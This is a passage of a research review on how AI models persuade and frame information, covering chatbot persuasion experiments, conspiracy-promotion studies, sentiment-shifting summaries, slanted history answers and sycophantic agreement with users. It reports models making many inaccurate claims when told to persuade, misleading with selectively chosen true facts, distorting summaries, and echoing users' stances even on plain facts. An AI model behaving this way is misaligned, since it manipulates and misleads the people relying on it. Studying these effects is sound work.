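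A model can also write a different story for each reader, which a magazine writer cannot do. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their lives, drafts the opening of a story about them, plans how the events would affect them, and suggests short continuations while they write the rest. In the first experiment, which had 1,007 American participants, one group used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a specialist's appointment because of cuts to medical training grants. In the second, which had 894 participants, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same general topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

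| Outcome | Compared with expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: feels close to own life | 0.36 SD | 0.80 SD |
| Science funding: support for policy | 0.16 SD | 0.10 SD (could be chance) |
| Satellites: feels close to own life | 0.38 SD | 0.90 SD |
| Satellites: support for policy | 0.54 SD | 0.67 SD |

The personalised stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but they changed policy views much more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this is because satellite security is the less polarising topic. Familiarity may also matter, since on science funding, people who knew little about the issue shifted by 0.32 SD compared with the expert's story, while people who knew more hardly shifted. The two experiments also measured policy views with different questions, which makes the gap between their results harder to interpret.

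Transportation, or absorption in the story, seems to have played only a small part. In a statistical analysis of both experiments, most of the indirect effect on attitudes ran through how close the risk felt, and the effect through absorption alone was near zero. This analysis can't establish causes, because the experiments didn't randomly assign how close people felt to the risk. The first experiment also compared stories with quite different plots. The expert's story was about a girl whose cancer had been cured by a new treatment, so the personalised story differed from it both in being about the participant and in being about a loss.

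A story like this, in which a cyberattack ruins your own commute, may make an attack feel closer than a report would, but it contains no evidence about how likely one is. Neither experiment included a group that read plain facts about the risk, so we can't tell from them whether a few good statistics would have changed policy views as much.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make judgments such as whether a particular student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations didn't make people more accurate, but people who read them followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Participants learned the correct answer after every decision,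 but they still didn't learn when to ignore a well-written explanation. The paper uses "narrative" to mean flowing prose, without characters or a plot, so the experiment is evidence about fluent explanations more than about stories.

### Eight ways for a chatbot to argue

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest comparison of stories and moral appeals with facts. In the study, 19 language models talked with 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

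The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. One simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The others were:

- give plenty of facts and evidence
- tell stories and share personal experiences
- tie the position to the listener's moral values (moral reframing)
- draw out the listener's views at length before arguing (deep canvassing)
- point out that other people agree
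- use the techniques of parliamentary debate
- choose freely among all of these

For the 20-mile speed limit, moral reframing might mean telling a conservative that the limit protects families and keeps order on the streets.

| Instruction | Effect compared with "be as persuasive as you can" |
|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.29 points |
| Next-best instruction | +1.37 points |
| Moral reframing, deep canvassing | Below zero |

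Models given the basic instruction moved people by 8.3 points, and models instructed to use facts moved them by 10.6. Storytelling added at most 1.37 points to the effect of the basic instruction and trailed facts by at least 0.9. Having the conversation mattered much more than the choice of strategy.

This probably didn't test stories at their most persuasive. A chatbot has no personal experiences, so it had to borrow or invent them, and a listener who knew that might not have been moved. It also had to tell its stories in short turns between the listener's replies, whereas Green and Brock's students read nine pages without interruption. The result is good evidence about the effect of telling a chatbot to argue with stories, but weaker evidence about stories in general.

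Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. The correlation across strategies was 0.76, but the uncertainty range was 0.05 to 0.99 because there were only eight strategies to compare. Across all conditions, which also varied the model and its training, density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so an instruction to use evidence could also have changed the messages' tone or length.

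### Faster than a debater

In a second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against skilled people. They recruited members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters picked the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.

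| Persuader | Opinion change (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did, which suggests that people didn't just give in to long messages.

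The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. However, people chose their own methods, so the comparison mixes good storytellers with poor ones. Every model in the opinion experiments had instructions to use information, so the project can't show how persuasive a model would have been if it had told stories at the same speed.

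Slowing a model down also reduces more than the facts it gives. Participants rated the slower version lower for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned (each by about 12 points out of 100), and for how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the chat (each by 6 to 7 points). The larger drops in the first two ratings fit the information explanation but don't rule out the others.

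Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months later. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, which began at 7.3 points among those who answered the follow-up, was no longer detectable.

Participants in these experiments didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine, and it is unclear whether a label would have protected them. Chu and Liu found that people thought less of a story labelled as written by an AI, regardless of who wrote it, and Marusich and colleagues cite several studies in which disclosing AI authorship lowered trust. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. These findings are compatible because a reader can like and trust a text less and still accept its facts. Readers also can't tell from an AI label which way a text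 leans.

### Do the facts need to say how sure they are?

Wording makes a difference even among factual answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied the detail and confidence of AI responses separately. In the study, 304 Americans rated factual claims and matters of opinion before and after reading a response. Detailed responses had more facts, statistics and citations. Confident ones used words like "clearly", and unconfident ones used words like "might".

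Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also shifted people's ratings, but were less likely to make them switch sides. So even a chatbot that gives all the evidence it needs to can lose some influence by framing its answer with too much certainty.

A text isn't always more persuasive when readers fail to notice which way it leans. Participants moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, and many of those who did had misread which side it was on. They misread it more often when the AI sounded unsure.

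### Opinions and signatures

The advantage of facts also seems to depend on the outcome measured. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments had 14,779 participants, and a signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate website.

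The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue increased their support for the petition the most, but increased signing the least. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan how they would act and 23.7 for a free mix of every strategy. Across the strategies, changes in opinion had no detectable correlation with gains in signatures. This resembles the split that Zebregs and colleagues found between attitudes and intentions, although none of the eight strategies was storytelling.

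One possible reason is that the two outcomes involve different people. The models changed opinions mainly among people who had been unconvinced, and gained signatures mainly from people who already agreed. People who already support disarmament don't need more facts about warheads, but may need a push to sign.

Facts can change behaviour if they are about the action itself. In the project with expert persuaders, a model told people concretely what a donation to Save the Children would achieve, then gave them a chance to donate from a £1 bonus. It raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

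### True facts chosen for one side

A selective list of true facts is still emphasis framing, so these findings don't show that only facts persuade. A model instructed to win an argument doesn't give a fair sample of the evidence. To build support for the 20-mile limit, for example, it could give a dozen true and encouraging figures and leave out the nearby town where injuries fell without a new limit.

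The 2025 experiments compared one-sided facts, stories and moral appeals. They show which of these works best in a short chat about politics, but they can't separate the effect of learning facts from the effect of learning only facts that favour one side. To do that, researchers would need to vary the number of facts and the balance between sides independently. For example, some people might read five facts about the speed limit and others twenty, with half of each group getting balanced facts and half getting facts from one side only. If twenty balanced facts left average opinion where five did, but twenty one-sided facts moved it much further than five did, most of the effect would come from how the facts were selected.

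In the closest existing test, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false. When allowed to lie, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it.

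In the third experiment, which had 818 participants, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims dropped to 5.9% when the model argued for the theories and 4.0% when it argued against them. The model still raised belief by 4.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against one. People who started equally unsure therefore ended up about 15.5 points apart after conversations that were mostly accurate on both sides. This gap is a fair estimate of how much a model can shift beliefs by selecting facts and arguing from them, with very few false claims.

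Accurate arguments against a conspiracy theory worked more than twice as well as accurate arguments for it, presumably because better ones were available. Part of this difference arose because, in about 15% of the conversations where the model was meant to argue for a theory, it argued against it or otherwise failed to make the case. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. But even when the model did as instructed, arguing for a theory had only 64% of the effect it had without the truth rule. A rule against false statements therefore limits framing but doesn't prevent it. Costello and colleagues call the remainder "paltering", or misleading people with true statements.

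It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possibilities: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The third would be a kind of framing effect, because the amount of evidence would persuade people regardless of its content. A long one-sided list can also look complete, which gives readers less reason to wonder what is missing.

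Moral reframing did badly as a debating technique in these results, but appeals to values may still influence people. A later section describes budget chatbots that stressed different values and swayed people's decisions.

### The cost in accuracy

Models that offer more facts also get a larger share of them wrong. In the 2025 experiments, a fact-checking model rated 81% of nearly 467,000 claims as more accurate than not. But when GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) was told to use information, 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's rate fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another when it was told to use information.

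Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, its training and its instructions. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an ordinary conversation.

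The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason the models persuaded people. When explicitly told to make up information, one model made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A developer could therefore make these models more accurate without necessarily making them less persuasive. Users also cannot judge a model's accuracy by how persuasive it is.

People were poor at spotting the errors. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

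The conspiracy experiments had a similar result. In the first, more than a quarter of the claims made by the model arguing for the theories were clearly false, yet people thought it was about as unbiased as the model arguing against them and rated its arguments as stronger. A second conversation that corrected the false claims one by one then lowered belief by 19 points, to below where it had started. A selective list of true facts is harder to correct, because a fact-checker would have to find what the model left out.

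## Summaries that change the tone of their source

Even a summary written with no agenda has to leave something out. If the result leans, that is a default slant, like a political lean in an ordinary answer. It differs from a deliberate slant, as when a chatbot told to win an argument omits facts or a shopping assistant pushes sponsored products. Summaries are easier to check than most answers because researchers can compare them with the source text. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) did this for product reviews and news interviews in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* They published a revised version that December, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), which added two more models and a test of whether a summary's changes to its source affect what people buy.

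### One tablet review, shortened

One of the examples is a customer's review of a Samsung tablet. The customer likes the price, the wallpaper and the apps, complains about the 8 GB of storage, adds that they "still really enjoy it most of the time", and ends by returning the tablet. The summary, by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, is accurate but differs from the review in three ways:

- **Dropping.** The price, the speed, the light weight and the remark about enjoying the tablet are gone.
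- **Reordering.** The review moves back and forth between praise and complaint. The summary puts all the praise in half a sentence at the start and then lists the complaints together.
- **Rewording.** Connection issues that happened "from time to time" become simply "connection issues".

GPT-4o-mini, which Alessa and colleagues used as a judge, labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* described the same summary more favourably, as a list of minor drawbacks weighed against the tablet's strengths. Both readings are reasonable, since the summary lost some of the customer's warmth and some of the disappointment.

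ScienceBlog describes a clearer case, in which a summary of a customer's headlamp review called the lamp bright, versatile and perfect for camping. The summary omitted the stiff headband, the awkward charging port and the two stars the customer had taken off.

The researchers also tested whether summaries favour the start of a text. They split each source into thirds and used software to score how similar in meaning each third was to the summary. A summary counted as front-loaded if the first third scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle third. In the first version of the paper, 5.9% of summaries were front-loaded, compared with 10.1% in the published version. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the measure leaves out the last third, which is where the tablet's owner mentions returning it.

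### Counting the changes

The main measure is the framing-change fraction, written φ (phi). The judge labels each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and φ is the share of pairs whose labels differ:

φ = (1/n) × Σ 1[source label ≠ summary label]

Here n is the number of pairs, and the bracketed term counts 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. An invented set of five reviews shows how it works:

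| Review | Source | Summary | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | Positive | Positive | 0 |
| Kettle | Positive | Neutral | 1 |
| Lamp | Neutral | Neutral | 0 |
| Radio | Negative | Positive | 1 |
| Charger | Negative | Negative | 0 |

So φ = (0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 5 = 40%. The radio summary, which completely reverses the tone of the review, counts the same as the kettle summary, which only loses the reviewer's enthusiasm. The charger summary counts as unchanged even if the customer also complained that the charger overheats and the summary mentions only the short cable.

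The real data were 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. The first version of the paper tested four models, and Alessa and colleagues added Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B after a peer reviewer asked for them.

| Model | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
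| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

Accounts of the study give different headline figures because the published version added two models. The first version reports 21.86%, the average of the eight rates for its four models. The published version reports 26.42%, the average of all twelve rates, which the university's press office gives as 26.5%.

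These rates may be higher than they would be for ordinary reviews. The first version of the paper describes the reviews as a random sample, but Alessa and colleagues told the peer reviewers that they had picked the 1,000 longest that fit within the models' limits. Long reviews probably mix praise and complaint more often, which makes their tone easier to change.

The judge's mistakes could also inflate the rates. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings, grouped into negative, neutral and positive, for 92% of 500 reviews. Labeling framing is a slightly different task, but suppose the judge is equally accurate at it and its errors on a review and on the summary are unrelated. It would then mislabel exactly one of the two in 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 14.7% of pairs, and so report a change in tone even if every summary kept the original. That is about the rate measured on reviews for three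 of the models. The errors are probably related, because a summary resembles its source, so the rate of false alarms should be lower than 14.7%. But false alarms could still account for a good part of the rate measured for those models.

One peer reviewer also objected that the study has no human summaries to compare with. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers aren't feasible, so the question is whether the models' changes are acceptable. That's reasonable for a company deciding whether to use a model, but without human summaries the study can't show whether models are worse than people. People make such changes too. For example, Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported that AI gave invented answers 60% of the time when asked about the products, but that figure came from a separate test on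 news events.

### Mostly towards neutral

The first version also breaks the changes down by direction. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among its four models, as a share of all summaries.

| Change | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 6.2–21.2% | 1.9–2.4% |
| Negative to neutral | 2.8–6.9% | 8.9–13.1% |
| Neutral to positive | 1.6–2.6% | 2.0–2.9% |
| Neutral to negative | 0.5–0.8% | 7.3–8.6% |
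| Negative to positive | 1.4–2.2% | 0.1–0.7% |
| Positive to negative | 0.2–1.8% | 0.0–0.1% |

For reviews, the most common change in tone was from positive to neutral. This doesn't fit well with UC San Diego's own account of the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, which describes the bias in summaries as a positive framing, or with ScienceBlog's report that the models lean positive. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries were more favourable than the original review 7.9% of the time and less favourable 8.1% of the time, so they had hardly any overall lean. Phi-3-mini's were less favourable more than twice as often as they were more favourable.

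The table doesn't show how many reviews were positive to begin with, so we can't tell from it whether the models tone down a larger share of positive reviews than negative ones. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 200 were negative. GPT-3.5 Turbo would then have been more likely to neutralize a negative review than a positive one, because it changed 39 negative reviews (about 20%) and 74 positive reviews (11%) to neutral.

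Summaries that drift towards neutral can still mislead shoppers. If the summaries of a glowing review and a scathing one are both lukewarm, a shopper can't use them to tell the good product from the bad one. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) examines the stage of training that uses human ratings and tries to identify which parts of the training objective remove the sentiment.

### Buying from the summary

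The researchers tested whether a change of tone affects decisions by having 70 people read either original product reviews or model summaries of them. The products included headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

The published abstract says people were "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap between 52% and 84% is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. According to ScienceBlog, participants were choosing between two manufacturers of the same kind of product. If so, 52% is close to what random choice would produce, and the 84% shows which product participants preferred, not how many would have bought either one.

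The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it is somewhat less certain than the reported statistics imply, because the test treated every choice as independent even though one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Each of the 70 people must have made several choices, since the result implies several hundred in total.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers deliberately chose extreme cases, in which a model had turned a negative or neutral review into a positive summary. In the first version of the paper, changes from negative to positive made up about 1 to 2% of review summaries, and adding changes from neutral to positive brings the total to about 4%. If each of those moved buyers by the full 32 points and no other change had any effect, the average effect across all review summaries would be 0.04 × 32, or about 1.3 points. Changes from positive to neutral could cancel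 some or all of that. The experiment therefore shows that a badly distorted summary can change a purchase, but it doesn't estimate the effect of a typical summary.

The summaries were also shorter and tidier than the originals, and a rambling review may put people off a product whatever it says. A third group that read summaries with the original tone would have separated the effect of tone from that of length and tidiness. UC San Diego's account doesn't mention any measure of whether participants noticed that something was missing.

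### The same claim in other words

The buying test changed both the selection of facts and the wording. In *FrameRef*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to change only the wording. They had a small model restate each of 191,817 short factual claims in five ways: attributing it to an authority, presenting it as the consensus, linking it to prestige, making it emotional, and making it sensational. For example, the claim that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas became something that "is widely acknowledged". A second model discarded restatements that changed the claim, including 19% of the consensus versions.

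To test whether the wording affected people, De Lima and colleagues showed 120 participants 20 claims each and asked whether each was accurate. Participants accepted 70.4% of the true claims and 45.0% of the false ones (d′ of about 0.66). The wording changed how often they accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones. The evidence for the effect on false claims is modest, since a result like it would turn up about one time in 26 even if wording made no difference.

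The wording affected even those people who said they knew the topic well, although they were much better than the others at telling true claims from false ones.

Some of these restatements change the content of a claim as well as its wording. "Widely acknowledged" implies that other people have accepted the claim, which a sensible reader might give some weight. The emotional version of the Vaughan claim, one of the paper's examples, mentions Texas but leaves out Dallas. Even so, a model that adds "experts agree" to a false claim while tidying up a paragraph could make it more believable without adding any evidence.

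### What a sentiment label misses

Three labels can't capture most of what this report calls a frame. The two answers about the 20-mile speed limit would probably both count as neutral, although one is about injuries and the other about money. If a model turned the first into the second, φ would be zero.

A neutral tone can hide a slant. In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) found that AI's measured tone in human rights reporting can reduce the representation of relevant voices and make misinformation more convincing. Their human evaluations also revealed patterns that an automated bias detector missed.

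However, φ also counts some changes that a good editor might make. If an interview is half pleasantries and half bad news, a useful summary will be gloomier than the original. Alessa and colleagues argued that a summary shouldn't favour any part of an interview, because every part is equally valid. We agree with the senior reviewer who handled the paper, who objected that there would then be no point in summarising. Customer reviews are a better test than interviews, because their whole purpose is to convey a judgement.

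Newer studies measure framing more directly. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) study how people perceive rewritten news, treating sentiment and framing as separate variables. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) tests three families of models on news and scores them separately on keeping the facts, recognising a frame and inverting it.

We also need better measurements of stronger models. The six that Alessa and colleagues tested are all small or old, and far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models may well follow a source more closely. But the two newest of the six, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, changed the tone of interviews most often, so we shouldn't assume that newer models will fix the problem.

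### Fifteen ways to keep the tone

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, 15 for summaries and three for factual errors. They tested the 15 on three of the models. The table shows φ without a remedy, φ with the best one, and how many of the 15 lowered φ at all.

| Model and source | No remedy | Best remedy | Number that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | 14.9% | 18.9% | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | 22.1% | 20.9% | 1 |
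| Llama-3-8B, reviews | 14.5% | 13.6% | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B, interviews | 21.9% | 21.0% | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini, reviews | 34.5% | 22.5% | 15 |
| Phi-3-mini, interviews | 26.2% | 24.9% | 5 |

Only Phi-3-mini's review summaries improved much, and they had the most room to improve. The method that worked best on them had the model explain its word choices as it wrote, and rejected any word whose explanation suggested that the model was reversing the sentiment or ignoring the middle of the text.

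Asking a model not to slant its summary is not a dependable fix. The simplest remedy, an instruction to be unbiased and preserve the original sentiment, worked best on interviews. It lowered φ by about one point in each model, which could be chance, especially since this was the best of 15 attempts. On reviews, the same instruction raised Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 14.9% to 24.0%.

The best remedy for Llama-3-8B's review summaries made negative words less likely at every step. This lowered φ by 0.9 points, but avoiding negative words makes it harder to convey a justified complaint. Coverage also worsened, with the share of front-loaded summaries rising from 7.0% to 18.4%. That share rose in all but one of the 90 combinations of remedy, model and source.

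These experiments summarised one review at a time, but the paragraph at the top of a shopping page usually combines many, so the choice of reviews also matters. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) sorts opinions by features such as sentiment and topic, then gives the model a small sample that represents each group. Its summaries reflected the range of opinion better than standard ones, which tended to overemphasise the majority view. A balanced sample ensures that complaints reach the model, but the model can still tone them down or leave them out.

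## History answers from GPT-4o compared with Wikipedia

Unlike a summary of a review, a chatbot's answer to a history question draws on many texts, so researchers testing it for bias have no single source to compare it with. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia as the comparison in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. People who read accounts of two historical events by OpenAI's GPT-4o ended up with slightly more liberal opinions than people who read Wikipedia's, although both were accurate and nobody had told the model to take a side.

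### Four accounts of the same events

The first event was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The second was a 1968 campaign by student groups called the Third World Liberation Front to get universities to teach the histories of ethnic minorities. The researchers chose these events because few Americans know much about them. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, quotes Karell as saying that the study would probably have found no effect for events like the September 11 attacks, because many people already have firm views about them.

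The experiment had 1,912 American participants. Each read about both events in one of four versions:

- Wikipedia's articles, lightly edited for length
- GPT-4o's default summaries, for which the model had only been told to act as a historian and teacher
- GPT-4o's summaries with a liberal slant
- GPT-4o's summaries with a conservative slant

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on what appears to be the same experiment, describes how the researchers produced the slanted versions. They gave the model questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, along with the answers a liberal or a conservative would give. They made sure that every version contained the answers to the same few factual questions, but the versions could differ in what else they included. To take an invented example, the model might write in one version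 that 65,000 workers walked out in solidarity, and in another that a five-day strike across several industries ended in failure. The experiment therefore tested the selection of facts as well as the wording.

After each text, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them.

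### A tenth of a point

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 SD |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 SD |

The default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. A shift of a tenth of a point is equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step on the scale while the rest don't move. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but that description fits mainly because the two averages happen to fall on either side of 3.5. Karell called the effects modest and said they might add up over many uses of a chatbot, which this experiment couldn't test.

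The default result needs replication. With about 480 readers per version, an experiment has only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.14 SD, and when the chance is that low, experiments that do find an effect tend to overestimate it. Recruiting more readers would solve only part of the problem, because everyone who read the default version saw the same two texts. Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarize other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, and its default summaries tended to have a liberal frame there too, even without the instruction to act as a historian. This makes it less likely that the liberal frame was peculiar to the two texts, but it doesn't show how readers would respond to the other summaries.

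When the researchers split readers by ideology, the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives. The liberal version moved all three groups by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, moving them 0.17 points.

Small groups are part of the explanation. If the three groups were about equal in size, a difference within one group would have to be about 0.15 points to be distinguishable from chance. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, and found moderate evidence of no default effect in each group. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, because the average across all readers can't change if no group's average does. The default summaries may well have nudged readers overall, but the data don't show which readers.

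Shu and colleagues report no measure of noticing in any of its three senses. Each participant read only one version and gave opinions only afterward, so there was no earlier answer to show whether anyone's view had changed. Half of the participants learned whether a person or an AI had written the text, but Karell and colleagues found that this made no significant difference to how many facts people remembered from the AI summaries.

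### Wikipedia has a frame too

Wikipedia's editors also decide what to include and what to stress, so a gap of 0.10 points could mean that GPT-4o leans left, that Wikipedia leans right, or that both lean the same way by different amounts. We can't tell from the experiment how far either source is from neutral. Karell and colleagues acknowledge that no source can be unbiased, Wikipedia included, and write that they wanted to compare AI summaries with something people would otherwise read.

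The liberal versions averaged 3.67 and the conservative versions 3.36, so the midpoint between them is about 3.52. The default summaries are 0.05 points to the liberal side of that midpoint, and Wikipedia is 0.05 points to the conservative side. The midpoint can't be assumed to be neutral either, because the two sets of instructions may not have slanted the summaries equally strongly. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have worked against the model's own lean.

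The default summaries may also have been easier to absorb. Karell and colleagues found that people who read them answered more factual questions correctly than people who read Wikipedia, by 0.48 SD, and that GPT-4o's sentences tended to be shorter and simpler. Readers who take in more of a story about strikers might sympathise with them more, even if both texts are equally slanted. Comparing the liberal and conservative versions largely avoids this problem, because GPT-4o wrote both. Their readers' opinions differed by 0.31 points, or roughly 0.4 SD. This is the study's best evidence that the framing of accurate history changes opinions, but it applies to slant that GPT-4o was instructed to add, and the evidence on its default slant is weaker.

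Probably no account of a strike is fully neutral, since any writer has to begin with somebody's aims or losses. But an account that gives both the workers' demands and the strike's failure, in either order, is fairer than one that gives only the demands.

### Training and instructions

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues that training models to predict text leads them by default to spread majority accounts of history at the expense of minority ones, and that later tuning to prevent offensive output can keep them from discussing sensitive subjects such as historical violence.

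Developers can also use tuning to reduce a slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is answering so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. Shu and colleagues tested the finished GPT-4o, so they can't tell which stage of training produced its lean.

Instructions can then change the frame, as they did in the liberal and conservative summaries. The results are sometimes blatant, as in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims. Slants that come from instructions are usually harder to see, like those in the budget advice in the next section.

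A model's default also depends on where people use it. In its own app, Anthropic gives Claude standing instructions to be even-handed, but businesses that build on the model can set it up to reflect their own values. Two people could therefore ask the same model the same question and get answers that are framed differently.

### The user's own wording

Users can slant an answer by how they phrase a question. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirming Our Biases?* on six models, using 160 prompts about ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each prompt contained a statement of belief and a yes-or-no question about it. Half of the prompts also included an instruction to focus on reasons and evidence either for or against the belief.

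Every prompt had a counterpart in which the user took the opposite stance. A model that ignored the user's stance would therefore agree with the user 50% of the time by coincidence, while one that always followed it would agree 100% of the time.

| Model | Told to support or challenge | Belief only stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% |
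| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% |

Explicit requests had a strong effect even on plain facts. On whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, the models followed the request 75% of the time. If they always followed requests that agreed with the textbook, they must also have followed about half of the requests that contradicted it. Some models brought in the geometry of curved surfaces, where the angles don't add up to 180 degrees, though few people asking about triangles have that in mind.

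Merely stating a belief had little effect. The models agreed with the user more than half the time by a statistically significant margin on four of the ten topics (climate change, freedom of speech, LGBT rights and the Second World War), but at rates of only 54% to 57%. With ten topics tested, one or two of these results might be due to chance, and only those on LGBT rights and the war would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. On the French Revolution, the models disagreed with the user more often than they agreed.

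A yes-or-no verdict is a crude measure of framing, however, because two answers can give the same verdict with different emphasis. Adas and colleagues also looked at the short explanations that came with the verdicts and found that, on matters of opinion, the models often picked arguments that supported their verdict and ignored the other side.

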